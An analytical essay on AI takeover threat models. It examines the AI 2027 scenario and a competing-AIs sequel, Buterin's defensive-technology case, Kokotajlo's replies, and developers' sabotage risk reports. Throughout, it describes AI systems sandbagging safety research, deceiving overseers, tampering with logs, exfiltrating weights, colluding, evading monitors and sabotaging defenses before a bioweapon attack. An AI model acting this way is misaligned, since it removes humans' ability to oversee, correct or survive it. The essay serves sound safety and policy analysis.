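*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (April 2025), is the fullest published example of an inside route. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, discovers signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. In one ending, the company shuts the model down. In the other, called the race ending, the company keeps using it because a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

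| Date in the story | What the AI systems do | What this requires | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do OpenBrain's research and run its cybersecurity, while holding back safety research that could expose them | Wide access, and monitors less capable than the model | Company rules only |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 wins over the committee that oversees it | The ability to set a successor's goals, and a committee afraid of losing the race | Company rules only |
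| December 2027 to mid-2028 | Agent-5 advises senior officials and gains control of OpenBrain's computing power | Advice good enough that people rarely overrule it | Almost none, apart from perhaps an occasional act of blackmail |
| 2028 | Agent-5 persuades the US military to deploy it widely and manages a huge program of robot factories | Fear of China, and generals willing to remove people from decisions | None, since officials agree to it |
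| 2029 | The American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor, supposedly to keep the peace | Two misaligned systems that can make a bargain and keep it | The terms of the peace deal |
| 2030 | The successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, then sends drones after the survivors | A robot economy that no longer needs people | Yes, by open force |

In the scenario, people last have a plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, more than two years before the attack. Agent-5 could plausibly try a coup that month, but it waits because people could probably still pull the plug. By 2030 it has gained so much through its position that the attack makes little difference to the outcome. Buterin disagrees with this last point because he thinks good defenses could still defeat the attack.

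*AI 2027* claims that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is easier to believe because officials in the story have other reasons to give Agent-5 power. Its advice is excellent, and a rival power seems about to catch up. Without those reasons the claim would be hard to believe, since typical lobbyists don't gain control of the army. If there were no race, the officials could wait, and Agent-5 would have to be far more persuasive for the story to work.

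Agent-4's plot is discovered, so the story is a useful test of the objection that long plots come to light. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also flag thoughts about deception and takeover. But the tools are known to give false alarms, and no single piece of evidence is conclusive. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so this route to takeover depends on a close human decision as well as on Agent-4's skill.

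The risk of takeover also depends on whether people can read a model's reasoning. In AI 2027, Agent-4 reasons in a form that people can't read. AI 2027 acknowledges that misalignment would be much easier to notice, and the story considerably more hopeful, if the systems that first automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English.

Rival AI systems might also expose a takeover plot. In the race ending, DeepCent's model is the only one that really understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal instead of warning anyone. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the setting by giving OpenBrain two American competitors that are one month behind. The president orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to examine each other. Elara-3 grows confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already tampered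 with its own logs and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The findings still lead the president to shut Agent-4 down in the United States.

The Chinese model, which is also misaligned, instead joins forces with Agent-4 inside DeepCent, although their goals initially differed. A rival therefore seems most useful as an informant if it is aligned, or if people can offer it more than the plotter can. Both scenarios are fictional, and people from the same project worked on both. They are better evidence that informing and colluding can each make sense for a rival than evidence of which would be more common.

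*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* also describes an AI insider defeating a perimeter defense. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to catch it, so it uses its role in the company's cybersecurity to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights, and it hides the evidence. Later it leaks the weights across the internet, where it has no official position. It then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, offering to help them resist American dominance if they run it on their national data centers.

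## Whether outside defenses still limit an AI insider

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, misaligned AI gains its power through trust, but it still has to finish with a biological attack, and being trusted doesn't help a virus get through an air filter. Vitalik Buterin's main disagreement with the scenario is about the biological attack.

### Buterin's case for defense

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's stay roughly where they were. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit ordinary buildings with sensors, filters and germ-killing lamps. He leaves aside whether superhuman AI will arrive as soon as the scenario predicts and whether it would be dangerous by default.

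His most detailed example is the virus. Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by *R*<sub>0</sub>, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if each case infects fewer than one other person. Buterin guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold, that tests telling infected people at once to stay home would cut it threefold, and that a modest boost to the immune defenses of the airways would cut it by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, the average number of people each case infects is

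*R*<sub>0</sub> / (4 × 3 × 1.5) = *R*<sub>0</sub> / 18.

The *R*<sub>0</sub> of a disease about as contagious as measles would fall from 15 to 0.83, and the disease would die out. The AI in the story uses a virus that spreads silently before it kills, so Buterin also wants environmental sensors that can detect unfamiliar genetic sequences before anyone falls ill.

Buterin is similarly optimistic about software. An AI that finds bugs helps attackers while only they have it. Once everyone has it, developers can run it on their own code and fix what it finds before release. Buterin admits that few cybersecurity experts are this hopeful, and part of his evidence, a trend line from a survey by an AI research tool, is weak. He has a better argument against *AI 2027* itself. If 100 million superintelligent AI copies can't write a program without serious flaws, then superintelligence must be much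 weaker than the scenario assumes.

Buterin's argument doesn't require these defenses to work perfectly. He expects a biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous whatever people do. But an AI that already has a powerful position has a lot to lose, so he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would discourage it from attacking.

How well outside defenses deter an AI insider depends on what the AI expects if it doesn't attack. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and its present position, including whatever it hopes to gain by waiting, at *v*. It attacks if its chance of success, *p*, is greater than *v*. If defenses cut *p* from 0.95 to 0.6, an AI with a *v* of 0.8 no longer attacks. An AI that expects its developers to delete it next month might have a *v* of 0.05, and would attack either way.

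Deterrence should therefore work better on a well-placed insider than on a cornered one. But a well-placed insider can use its position to weaken the defenses while it waits, which raises *p* again. In that case deterrence only delays the attack, which helps only if people use the time to find out what the AI is doing.

A deterred AI can still bargain. In the AI Futures Project's story about competing AI systems, the two misaligned systems put their chance of takeover at about 10 percent and decide to negotiate. Their aligned American rival, Elara-3, would probably win a war but wants to avoid the deaths, so it gives them three quarters of space beyond Earth in exchange for peace. Deterrence saves a great many lives in the story, but the misaligned systems still get most of the universe by threatening an attack that would probably have failed.

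### What the defenses depend on

Buterin names three preconditions for protecting more than a small group of enthusiasts:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control all of them.
2. The leading AI can't hack the defenses of every other country or city and disable them immediately.
3. The leading AI doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

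An inside route can give an AI system exactly the positions that these preconditions deny it.

Buterin thinks control of the police could end up either spread out or concentrated. Some countries have national police forces and others have local ones, and he worries that governments will "get lazy" and all depend on the contractor Palantir. Local control also offers less protection if every city's police force runs the same AI model, since the copies may fail together. A misaligned AI might not need every force, only enough units to block the rest. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is mainly about human plotters, points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those could stop other forces from intervening.

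The second precondition is about hacking, which an AI system with maintenance access to a city's network may not need to do. Buterin expects some software flaws to survive even with excellent bug-finding tools, partly because people's intentions are complicated and hard to write down precisely. He thinks this difficulty doesn't matter for a question like whether an attacker can gain full control of the systems that keep people alive. That seems right for an outsider, but with an insider, the difficulty of specifying the owner's intentions is most of the problem. A flawless program will carry out a harmful command from an agent that has permission to give it, and only a good account of what the owner wanted would show that anything was wrong.

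To protect people against AI persuasion, Buterin wants them to have an AI adviser that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. A superhumanly persuasive AI would then face a person helped by an adviser only slightly less capable than itself. He grants that getting everyone to use one in a short time would be very hard, but thinks it might be enough if the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions had them.

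Kokotajlo (2025), who led the writing of *AI 2027*, doesn't think such loyal AI advisers would exist. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he replies that in the scenario's race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, although OpenBrain believes it has. By the time a minor company or some academics could work out how, the leading AI would be able to bury them in regulation and distractions.

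Kokotajlo accepts part of Buterin's case. He agrees that longer timelines leave more room for defense, and suspects that real events would be messier than the strike in his scenario. He also thinks Buterin's preconditions would be enough to prevent a sudden, total victory, but not enough to win the war that followed. He writes that France might protect its power grid from a superintelligent hacker and still have to beat an army of robots built in the United States and China.

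This is the strongest part of his reply, because an AI system gains robots and factories by being trusted. Air filters and secure networks can turn a quick defeat into a long war, but a long war favors the side with more factories.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario in which misaligned AI systems fail to take over even though corporate and political leaders already trust them, or one that explains why the leaders never came to trust them. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, has published a scenario for d/acc that Buterin contributed to. The institute's announcement describes a future in which coordination tools drive progress in science, governance and infrastructure, and doesn't mention a takeover attempt.

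### Who would build the defenses

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic problem in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. In *AI 2027*, all the best AI systems belong to one misaligned coalition, and new defensive technology would come from them. If a device would block a takeover, they could fail to invent it or build a poor version. Buterin had suggested a wearable device that prints and injects treatments for new infections. Kokotajlo similarly argued that if every superintelligence is misaligned, the only ones able to build the device have a reason to sabotage it.

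Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubted that misaligned AIs could hold back ideas for defenses without giving themselves away. In his example, people at OpenBrain want good defenses because they don't want to die, so they ask the AI for its 50 most promising ideas and separately ask human experts for theirs. A great idea that appears only on the experts' list would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. The company could then train the AI to stop, which might even remove the misalignment. Davidson conceded that a real company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble and that it was unclear how much the test would help.

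Kokotajlo replied that if OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrated power, they would be developing better ways to govern the company and lobbying to make them compulsory. They aren't, but most people don't treat this as proof of bad intentions, because there is no consensus that the company obviously should. He argued that a misaligned AI could likewise make a show of funding impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Some employees would conclude that it was dangerous but fail to persuade enough of their colleagues.

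Another researcher in the thread, Lukas Finnveden, thought the analogy depended on who was suspicious. A few nonprofits can't make OpenAI change course, but the US government and most of civil society together probably could. He thought a whole company giving orders to its own AI was more like the second case. Kokotajlo conceded this, explaining that he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and worried about China, terrorists and competitors, while only a few junior employees suspected it.

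The two sides agree more than they first appear to. Sabotage is risky for an AI if the company's leaders distrust it and check its work, but if they trust it, a missing idea won't alarm them. The Hugging Face incident gives Kokotajlo's side some support, because OpenAI staff saw no need to stop the run when they first traced suspicious traffic to their own agents.

Davidson's test also has a gap, because it can reveal an idea that the AI left out but not one that it carried out badly. This matters more for some defenses than for others. Anyone with a particle counter can check whether an air filter works, whoever designed it. It would be much harder to discover that a vaccine system works against every known virus but fails against one that the AI plans to release.

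Mathematical proof goes furthest toward solving this problem, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Lean (2026), from the makers of a programming language for writing code and proofs, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, into the language. The converted program passed the existing tests, and the AI proved it correct. A small program called a kernel checks each step of such a proof. Several independent kernels exist, and anyone can write another. People who trust the kernels could therefore rely on the result even if a misaligned AI wrote the proof.

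They would also have to understand what the AI had proved. The central theorem about zlib is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data, as long as the data is within a size limit. This guarantee is useful, but it would also hold for a "compressor" that left every file unchanged. The ordinary tests presumably rule this out for zlib, but the specification for a much more complicated defensive system might have gaps that nobody notices.

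One commenter, Thane Ruthenis, considered tools that a superintelligence might give people to check whether it was keeping a bargain. He expected it to exploit bugs in the proof checkers or predictable errors in human understanding, even if the tools came with mathematical proofs. Checking the proofs with several independently written kernels makes the bugs harder to exploit but does nothing about errors in human understanding, which seems the more serious problem.

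The labor needed to write proofs used to be another obstacle. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to turn a 166-page mathematical paper from OpenAI into a form that Lean can check. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first figure counts hours of human labor and the second counts elapsed time with an unstated amount of computing. Even so, the drop is large enough to suggest that proofs could soon be practical for far more software than they cover now. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* reports that Buterin has since argued that proofs written with AI help could be the best protection against serious flaws in cryptography and blockchain systems.

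### Whether a rival could keep up

Buterin's scenario depends on a second-strongest AI that is on people's side. Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly superintelligence, backed by a technology company, could prepare against any particular method of attack, but he doubts that one would be available in time. He thinks the leading companies would merge with their competitors, drive them out of business with better products or hold them back through politics. Even a friendly AI only six months behind the leader would probably lose, because the leader could think of an attack its rival had missed.

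Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine for the defender. Installing equipment across a country takes years, but so does a physical takeover. In a hypothetical case where each side needs three years to build and the defender starts six months late, the defender has finished 83 percent of the work when the attacker is ready. That may be enough to spoil the attack.

The same delay matters much more in software. If AI systems make research ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old speed, and a new method of breaking into computers can be used without first building a factory. Davidson therefore has the stronger argument about filters and factories, and Kokotajlo about hacking and persuasion. A takeover attempt could involve all four. An attacker that disabled the defender's construction software could turn a small lead in computing into a large one in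 filters.

Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would still need an aligned AI, and he expected the extra work of making one to take more than three months. Davidson instead concluded that if one aligned rival can do a lot of good, a world where only one laboratory solves alignment is safer than it looks, and merging all the laboratories into a single project is a mistake.

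Finnveden thought that if no rival AI were aligned, the misaligned systems would probably work together to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". He considered a case where the US military buys AI from several companies, so that different units run on different systems. That would help if at least some of those systems were aligned, but he thought collusion among systems far more intelligent than people would be extremely hard to prevent.

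Davidson asked why they would make deals only with one another. People could offer a misaligned AI a reward for exposing the rest, and it would take only one to accept. People also have courts and contracts that they are committed to upholding, whereas AI systems plotting to seize power by breaking the law have less reason to believe each other's promises. Finnveden favored trying such offers but didn't expect them to be reliable:

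- An AI that wants a large share of all future resources would need an offer that people are unlikely to make.
- A small group of people could pay a modest reward, but couldn't easily give an AI legal rights that later governments would respect.
- People might be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth about the others.

On the last point, Davidson replied that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself out of the company. But he conceded that a careful AI might choose only plots too complicated for an informant to explain. None of the participants had evidence about how real systems would bargain, so the exchange mostly shows what a defense based on rivalry would need.

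### Relying on an AI for protection from itself

A large enough lead could remove the rival altogether, as Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, describes in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*. People will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need it to find flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to spot fraud at very high speed, and armies may need it against other armies' AI.

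Cotra calls such dependence "extremely precarious" even if no company pulls far ahead, because misaligned systems trained in similar ways might cooperate against the governments that rely on them. The top companies are now within a few months of one another, but when AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months can become a very large difference in ability. In Cotra's example, people might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude," because no other AI or human institution could defend against the leading system.

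A company far ahead of its rivals would be dangerous even if its AI weren't misaligned. If the model faithfully obeyed the company's chief executive, the government would be in a similar position, with its police and army depending on a private firm. Keeping several companies close together would help, but she notes that a tighter race leaves each of them less time for safety. She is interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, which would spread the leader's power more widely. This would do much less about a misaligned model, since everyone who bought it for protection would be running the same misaligned model.

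The leading developers already plan to have AI do much of the defending. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September 2026 that "powerful, aligned AI" would be necessary to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures. Pachocki called this a primary focus of how OpenAI would deploy its models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intend to use AI more and more in their safety work. People must either check everything the AI does, which slows the work, or stop checking and give it the power to take over.

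Using AI to defend software may still be the best plan available, because people working without AI probably couldn't patch flaws as fast as AI can find them. But the plan works only if the defending AI is aligned, or if people can check its work without relying on another copy of it.

### Six defenses compared

An attacker-independent defense, such as an air filter, is more useful against an insider than one that checks for permission, but an insider may still be able to sabotage it. A defense's usefulness also depends on who builds and maintains it, and whether an AI insider could switch it off before an attack. The table below applies these tests to six defenses.

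| Defense | Does it work whoever attacks? | Who builds and runs it? | Could an AI insider switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air filtration | Yes, against airborne germs | Manufacturers and building owners | Building by building, or all at once if they share remote controls |
| Pathogen detection | The sensor does, but the alarm depends on whoever analyzes the data | Laboratories, health agencies and device makers | Yes, if it runs the analysis or sends out the updates |
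| Formally verified software | Yes, for the properties proved | Developers, increasingly with AI; outsiders can check the proofs | Not by finding a bug that the proof excludes, but it could replace the program or issue authorized commands |
| Access control | No, it admits anyone with permission | Each institution, perhaps with AI agents | Yes, where it manages accounts; elsewhere it has to break in |
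| Identity checks | No, they show who is asking but not why | Governments and companies | Yes, where it issues credentials; elsewhere it needs a false or borrowed identity |
| Personal AI advisers | Only if the adviser doesn't share the attacker's aims | Usually an AI company, even if the user runs the model at home | Perhaps without trying, if both come from the same misaligned model |

Air filters hold up best against an AI insider because they have no list of approved users. A filter traps particles physically, and once installed it keeps working without advice or updates from an AI. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, suggested three ways an AI might get around filters. It might make preparing for disaster seem embarrassing, so that few people bought them. It might design a virus together with filters that stopped every virus except that one, though he acknowledged that this might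 be impossible. Or it might keep a list of the people who had protection and send drones after them. The last is the hardest to counter, because a filter protects people only from what is in the air.

Detection is more vulnerable to an AI insider because it depends on software. Buterin's *d/acc* describes a hypothetical pandemic in 2042 that people defeat partly with pocket devices that test the air. A day after scientists sequence the new virus, the devices receive an update that lets them recognize it. This design is good against a natural disease, and it works no matter who released the virus. But an AI system that prepared the updates could leave out one sequence, and millions of people would carry testers that couldn't detect that virus. Laboratories that run separate software and publish their raw data would make the omission much easier to notice.

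Buterin's figures for the three health measures show how much the alarm matters. If an AI insider can disable the tests but not the filters or the immune boost, protection falls from a factor of 18 to 4 × 1.5 = 6. A disease with an *R*<sub>0</sub> of 15 would then spread, with each case infecting 2.5 people, or 3.75 if only the filters still worked. A disease with an *R*<sub>0</sub> of 3 would die out in both situations, at 0.5 and 0.75 new infections per case. Even if every other measure failed, the filters would therefore force an attacker to use a disease with an *R*<sub>0</sub> above 4 instead of above 1.

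Verified software protects against attackers who exploit bugs, including an AI insider at one company that tries to break into another. It doesn't restrain an agent whose commands the software is supposed to obey. Formal methods can also help a little with permissions. Cook mentions that people can prove that a set of security policies is consistent. That would catch contradictory rules, but a consistent policy can still give an AI system far too much access.

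Access control and identity checks lose most of their value at the institution that hired the AI, because the AI passes them legitimately, but they remain useful elsewhere. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 runs tens of thousands of disguised accounts to spread its message and works with terrorist groups to make viruses. Checking who is behind an account or who is ordering dangerous biological materials would hinder both. Newer identity systems can make such checks less intrusive. *d/acc* points to government IDs that use zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove one fact about themselves, such as their age, without revealing anything else.

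Personal advisers are the most doubtful of the six. Simple ones already exist, and Buterin cites a Taiwanese app that scans messages for scams on the user's own phone. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) describes his own, more ambitious attempt, which he presents as a starting point, warning readers not to copy it and assume that it is secure. Running a model at home keeps the owner's data away from the company that made the model and prevents the company from changing it without the owner's consent, but it doesn't change the goals the model acquired in training.

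An AI adviser would be much more useful if people could test whether it was aligned. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought whether people could do this might matter more than whether anyone could build an aligned AI of human ability by 2028. A misaligned AI would have to stop people from discovering how to run such a test, perhaps for a long time. Lifland thought a superintelligence could probably do so, but that having to do it might seriously constrain a system only somewhat more capable than people.

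### When the inside route ends in an attack

Outside defenses keep the most value if people installed them before the AI system gained its position and they work without its help. Examples include filters already on the wall, and verified software in a power station or water plant, if the AI doesn't administer it and people checked its specification themselves. Detection keeps its value if several laboratories can raise the alarm independently. These defenses won't stop an AI system from gaining influence inside an institution, but they can reduce the harm it could do to everyone outside. In the formula for the remaining risk, they raise *i*, the fraction of inside risk that outside defenses remove. The strong version of the insider argument holds only if *i* is close to zero, so it is probably wrong about routes that end in a biological or cyber attack.

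Defenses lose much of their value if they depend on one center, such as a national network of sensors run by a single AI system. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep", making people harder to hurt, than "hunt down all the wolves", because a powerful AI could subvert a top-down system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo would also protect people this way where possible, but notes that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since nobody could make everyone impossible to kill. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the most powerful AI systems have to be aligned.

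The threat of an insider is thus a reason to favor the decentralized part of d/acc over centrally run defenses, and to start early. The record on starting early isn't encouraging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, asked in the same thread why, if defense was supposed to stay ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems encouraged. *d/acc* suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give a power company a reason to secure its network before an attack. Whether the company would also be liable if it voluntarily gave an AI agent the controls would depend on how the law defined "takes over".

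If an AI system never needs to attack, these defenses have much less to block. When officials keep giving it more authority because its advice is good, no pathogen alarm goes off, and the software that carries out their decisions is working correctly. A loyal AI adviser might warn the officials, but developers would first have to succeed in building one.

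## How much of the takeover risk lies inside institutions

The value of outside defenses depends on what share of the takeover risk ends in an attack they could block, rather than in a takeover that needs no such attack. Two people who agree about everything that might happen can still give very different estimates of that share because they count scenarios differently.

### Two ways of counting

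Suppose a drug company uses a misaligned AI system in its research department. The system uses its job to design a pathogen, then tricks an unconnected laboratory into making it. This path counts as inside if we classify it by where it begins, because the company gave the system its access, but as outside if we classify it by where its decisive step occurs, because the plan fails if the laboratory refuses the order.

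Classing a path to takeover by how it begins is fairly easy, since somebody either granted the access or didn't. Classing it by its decisive step, the point after which humans can no longer stop the takeover, is harder because people may disagree about when that is. In *AI 2027*, humans have already lost before the biological attack, so the decisive step happens inside the laboratory and the government. Buterin thinks good defenses could still have beaten the attack, which would make the attack itself the decisive step.

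The same events can therefore change class depending on how good the defenses are. Someone who makes the insider argument, that defenses are useless because the decisive steps happen inside institutions, may have already assumed that the defenses would fail.

A path can also begin outside institutions and end inside them, as when a government accepts help from the leaked copies of Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project's story. The example below omits these paths to keep the arithmetic simple.

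### An illustrative split

Take 100 units of takeover risk and divide them into three classes:

- 40 units are inside throughout, as when officials hand over authority until they can't take it back.
- 35 units are inside then outside, as with the drug company's AI system.
- 25 units are outside throughout, as when a stranger runs a downloaded model that attacks from rented computers.

The percentages here are invented, and no published source gives a split like this. In this split, 75 percent of the takeover risk lies inside institutions if we count by where takeovers begin, but only 40 percent does if we count by where their decisive steps happen.

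Now suppose that hardening stops 60 percent of the attempts to cross an institution's boundary from outside. This removes 0.6 × (35 + 25) = 36 units of risk. It doesn't reduce the 40 units that involve no such crossing, so 64 of the 100 units remain.

The remaining risk is 64 units whether we count cases by where they begin or by where their decisive step occurs. If we count by beginnings, the inside share *s* in the formula is 0.75, and defenses remove 21 of those 75 units, so *i* is 0.28. If we count by decisive steps, *s* is 0.4 and *i* is zero. People who disagree about whether the inside share is 75 or 40 percent may therefore only be using different definitions. Their disagreement is substantive if they differ about the size of the middle class of cases or about how well defenses work against it.

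An AI insider could weaken those defenses before it needs to get past them, for example by leaving a flaw in software that other institutions use. If hardening then stops only 20 percent of the risk in the middle class, it removes 0.2 × 35 + 0.6 × 25 = 22 units. The table compares this with a split that assigns much more of the risk to takeovers that stay inside institutions throughout.

| Inside throughout / inside then outside / outside throughout | Removed if hardening works fully | Removed if insiders weaken it |
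|---|---|---|
| 40 / 35 / 25 | 36 | 22 |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 18 | 10 |

The benefit of hardening is 36 units under the first split but only 18 under the second. Sabotage by insiders reduces the benefit almost as much under the first split, so whether an AI insider can tamper with other institutions' defenses matters nearly as much as where the risk lies.

The 60 percent also has to describe whole takeover attempts, not single tries. If an AI system can try three times, and each try has an independent 60 percent chance of failing, at least one try succeeds 78 percent of the time. If it has to get past three institutions, with one try at each, it succeeds 6 percent of the time. A single escape from a laboratory is more like the first case, and a takeover that needs many hospitals, power stations and army bases at once is more like the second.

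Stopping an attack also doesn't remove the attacker. Hardening under the first split stops 21 units of risk from insiders who tried to cross a boundary. If a third of those insiders went undetected and later succeeded without crossing one, 7 units of risk would return, reducing the net benefit from 36 to 29.

### What developers' risk reports cover

Anthropic has published several ratings of a threat similar to the one in the insider argument. In its 2025 pilot report, it judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. METR (2025) reviewed the pilot report with access to unredacted drafts. Its review lists nine risk pathways, including poisoned training data for later models and leaks that damage the developer.

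Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* has eight pathways, without the one about leaks. Only one, self-exfiltration, plainly takes the AI system out of the institution that gave it access. In this pathway, the system copies its own weights to computers elsewhere and operates from there.

Anthropic defines sabotage as misuse of powerful access within an organization, so every pathway begins inside by definition. The list also doesn't weight the pathways, and one of them could carry more risk than the other seven together. We therefore can't conclude from the list that seven eighths of the risk is inside.

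The pathways also end before the final harm occurs. Anthropic treats sabotage as a priority if it could make a global catastrophe much more likely, for instance by raising its probability by half. Suppose sabotage inside a laboratory raises the chance of a catastrophe from 4 to 6 percent, and the catastrophe would involve an attack on other countries. The added risk would originate in the laboratory, but the attack might still be the decisive step.

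The ratings have risen over time, and the outside checks have varied.

| Assessment | Rating | Outside check on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot (Claude Opus 4 and 4.1) | Very low but not negligible | Review by METR |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | Very low but not negligible | METR agreed, but found parts of the case weak |
| June 2026 (Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5) | Very low, but higher than before Claude Mythos Preview | METR tested only the ability to automate AI research |
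| August 2026 (Mythos 5 and an internal model) | Low | No external review requested when the report came out |

For the February rating, METR (2026) reviewed both the version of the sabotage report it first received and Anthropic's later revision, and recommends that readers use its review of the first version. In that review, METR admitted that it would have been less confident if Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Those weeks are good evidence that the model doesn't often behave recklessly, but much weaker evidence that it isn't a patient insider, because a patient insider wouldn't cause incidents at that stage either.

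Anthropic (2025) reported that evidence from its pilot was strongly reassuring about harm that would require a model to work reliably for a long time without being caught, but less reassuring about other kinds of harm. The inside routes to takeover mostly require this kind of work, so in 2025 they were probably the routes Claude was least able to complete. The evidence becomes less reassuring as models get better at long tasks.

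In August 2026, Anthropic raised the rating for misuse of access inside an organization from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after companies disclosed how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The agents in those tests had started inside an AI company and broken into other organizations, so the evidence for the increase came from the middle category.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes the August rating and is inclined to call the risk "medium". He objects that ruling out eight listed pathways is little evidence against unlisted ones. He also notes that the incident at OpenAI corrupted part of OpenAI's training process even though no agent set out to sabotage safety research. Anthropic's argument depends on the company noticing misbehavior, and he doubts it would, because it missed its own agents' break-ins until it searched old records.

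When thezvi wrote about the August report, nobody outside Anthropic had formally checked it. In April, Anthropic had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to request an external review, but he says the trust had not used it. The report includes a review by Claude, which raised some of the same doubts he did. He also notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so nobody can convert them into units of risk like those in the example.

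### Internal deployment is a different question

Delaney and colleagues consider the risks from AI systems that a company uses internally "distinct from, and sometimes greater than" the risks from those it releases, because of the internal models' access, their head start on public models and the lack of outside scrutiny. Stix and colleagues think internal deployment of highly advanced systems could carry more risk than earlier public releases did, depending on how well the company governs it. Neither group estimates the size of the difference.

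These views support the insider argument less directly than they seem to, because external deployment can also create insiders. A model sold to a ministry is externally deployed, but it has authorized access inside the ministry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gives two examples of sabotage inside institutions, one targeting research at other large AI developers and the other targeting decisions in major governments. Anthropic had left both pathways out of its assessment of Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, and added them for Fable 5 because that model was going on general release.

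If half of all takeover risk came from AI developers' internal deployment, the share of takeover risk that begins inside trusted institutions could still be 90 percent, because most of the other half might come from models inside customers' institutions.

The definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't show how much of the risk lies inside institutions, because a system could meet it from a laboratory's own servers or from a stranger's laptop. Delaney et al. and Stix et al. both quote the 2025 edition as acknowledging that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

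### The case for outside routes

The developers' reports assess what their own models might do with access, so they are of little use for assessing models that nobody in authority has given access. The clearest case is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them, remove their safeguards or train them further. A laboratory can switch off its own model if it finds that the model is misaligned, but nobody can recall every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

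People who could run such a model also far outnumber leading laboratories. Suppose that 1,000 groups run powerful open-weight models and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of producing a takeover attempt. They would produce an average of one attempt a year, while five laboratories with a 5 percent annual chance each would produce one every four years. Outsiders would then account for four fifths of the attempts.

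Outside attempts might be much less likely to succeed, though. An AI insider at a laboratory may have enormous computing power and the trust of its users, while a downloaded model starts with only the computing power its owner can afford. If 1 in 20 inside attempts succeeded but only 1 in 1,000 outside ones did, about 93 percent of the risk would be inside. If 1 in 50 outside attempts succeeded instead, about 62 percent would be outside. These figures are invented, but the split depends almost entirely on how often outside attempts succeed, which nobody has measured.

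The share of takeover risk inside institutions also depends on how far the best internal models are ahead of public ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic doesn't plan to release an internal model called Model 2. When tested on diagnosing research problems that Anthropic had already solved, Model 2 succeeded 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. On Anthropic's general index of capability, however, its lead was only about a month of progress. If gaps between internal and public models stay that small, an insider's advantage will come mostly from its access.

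A stolen model could combine a laboratory's capabilities with an outsider's freedom. Delaney and colleagues warn that thieves could remove its safety training or use it to automate their own AI research. They don't think a model in internal use is any easier to steal than one on public release. The path to takeover begins outside the institution if a person breaks in and steals the weights, but it begins inside and moves outside if the model copies itself out. Anthropic argues that it would probably catch and contain such an escape, but thezvi finds the argument unconvincing and expects that an escape by Model 2 would be quite bad.

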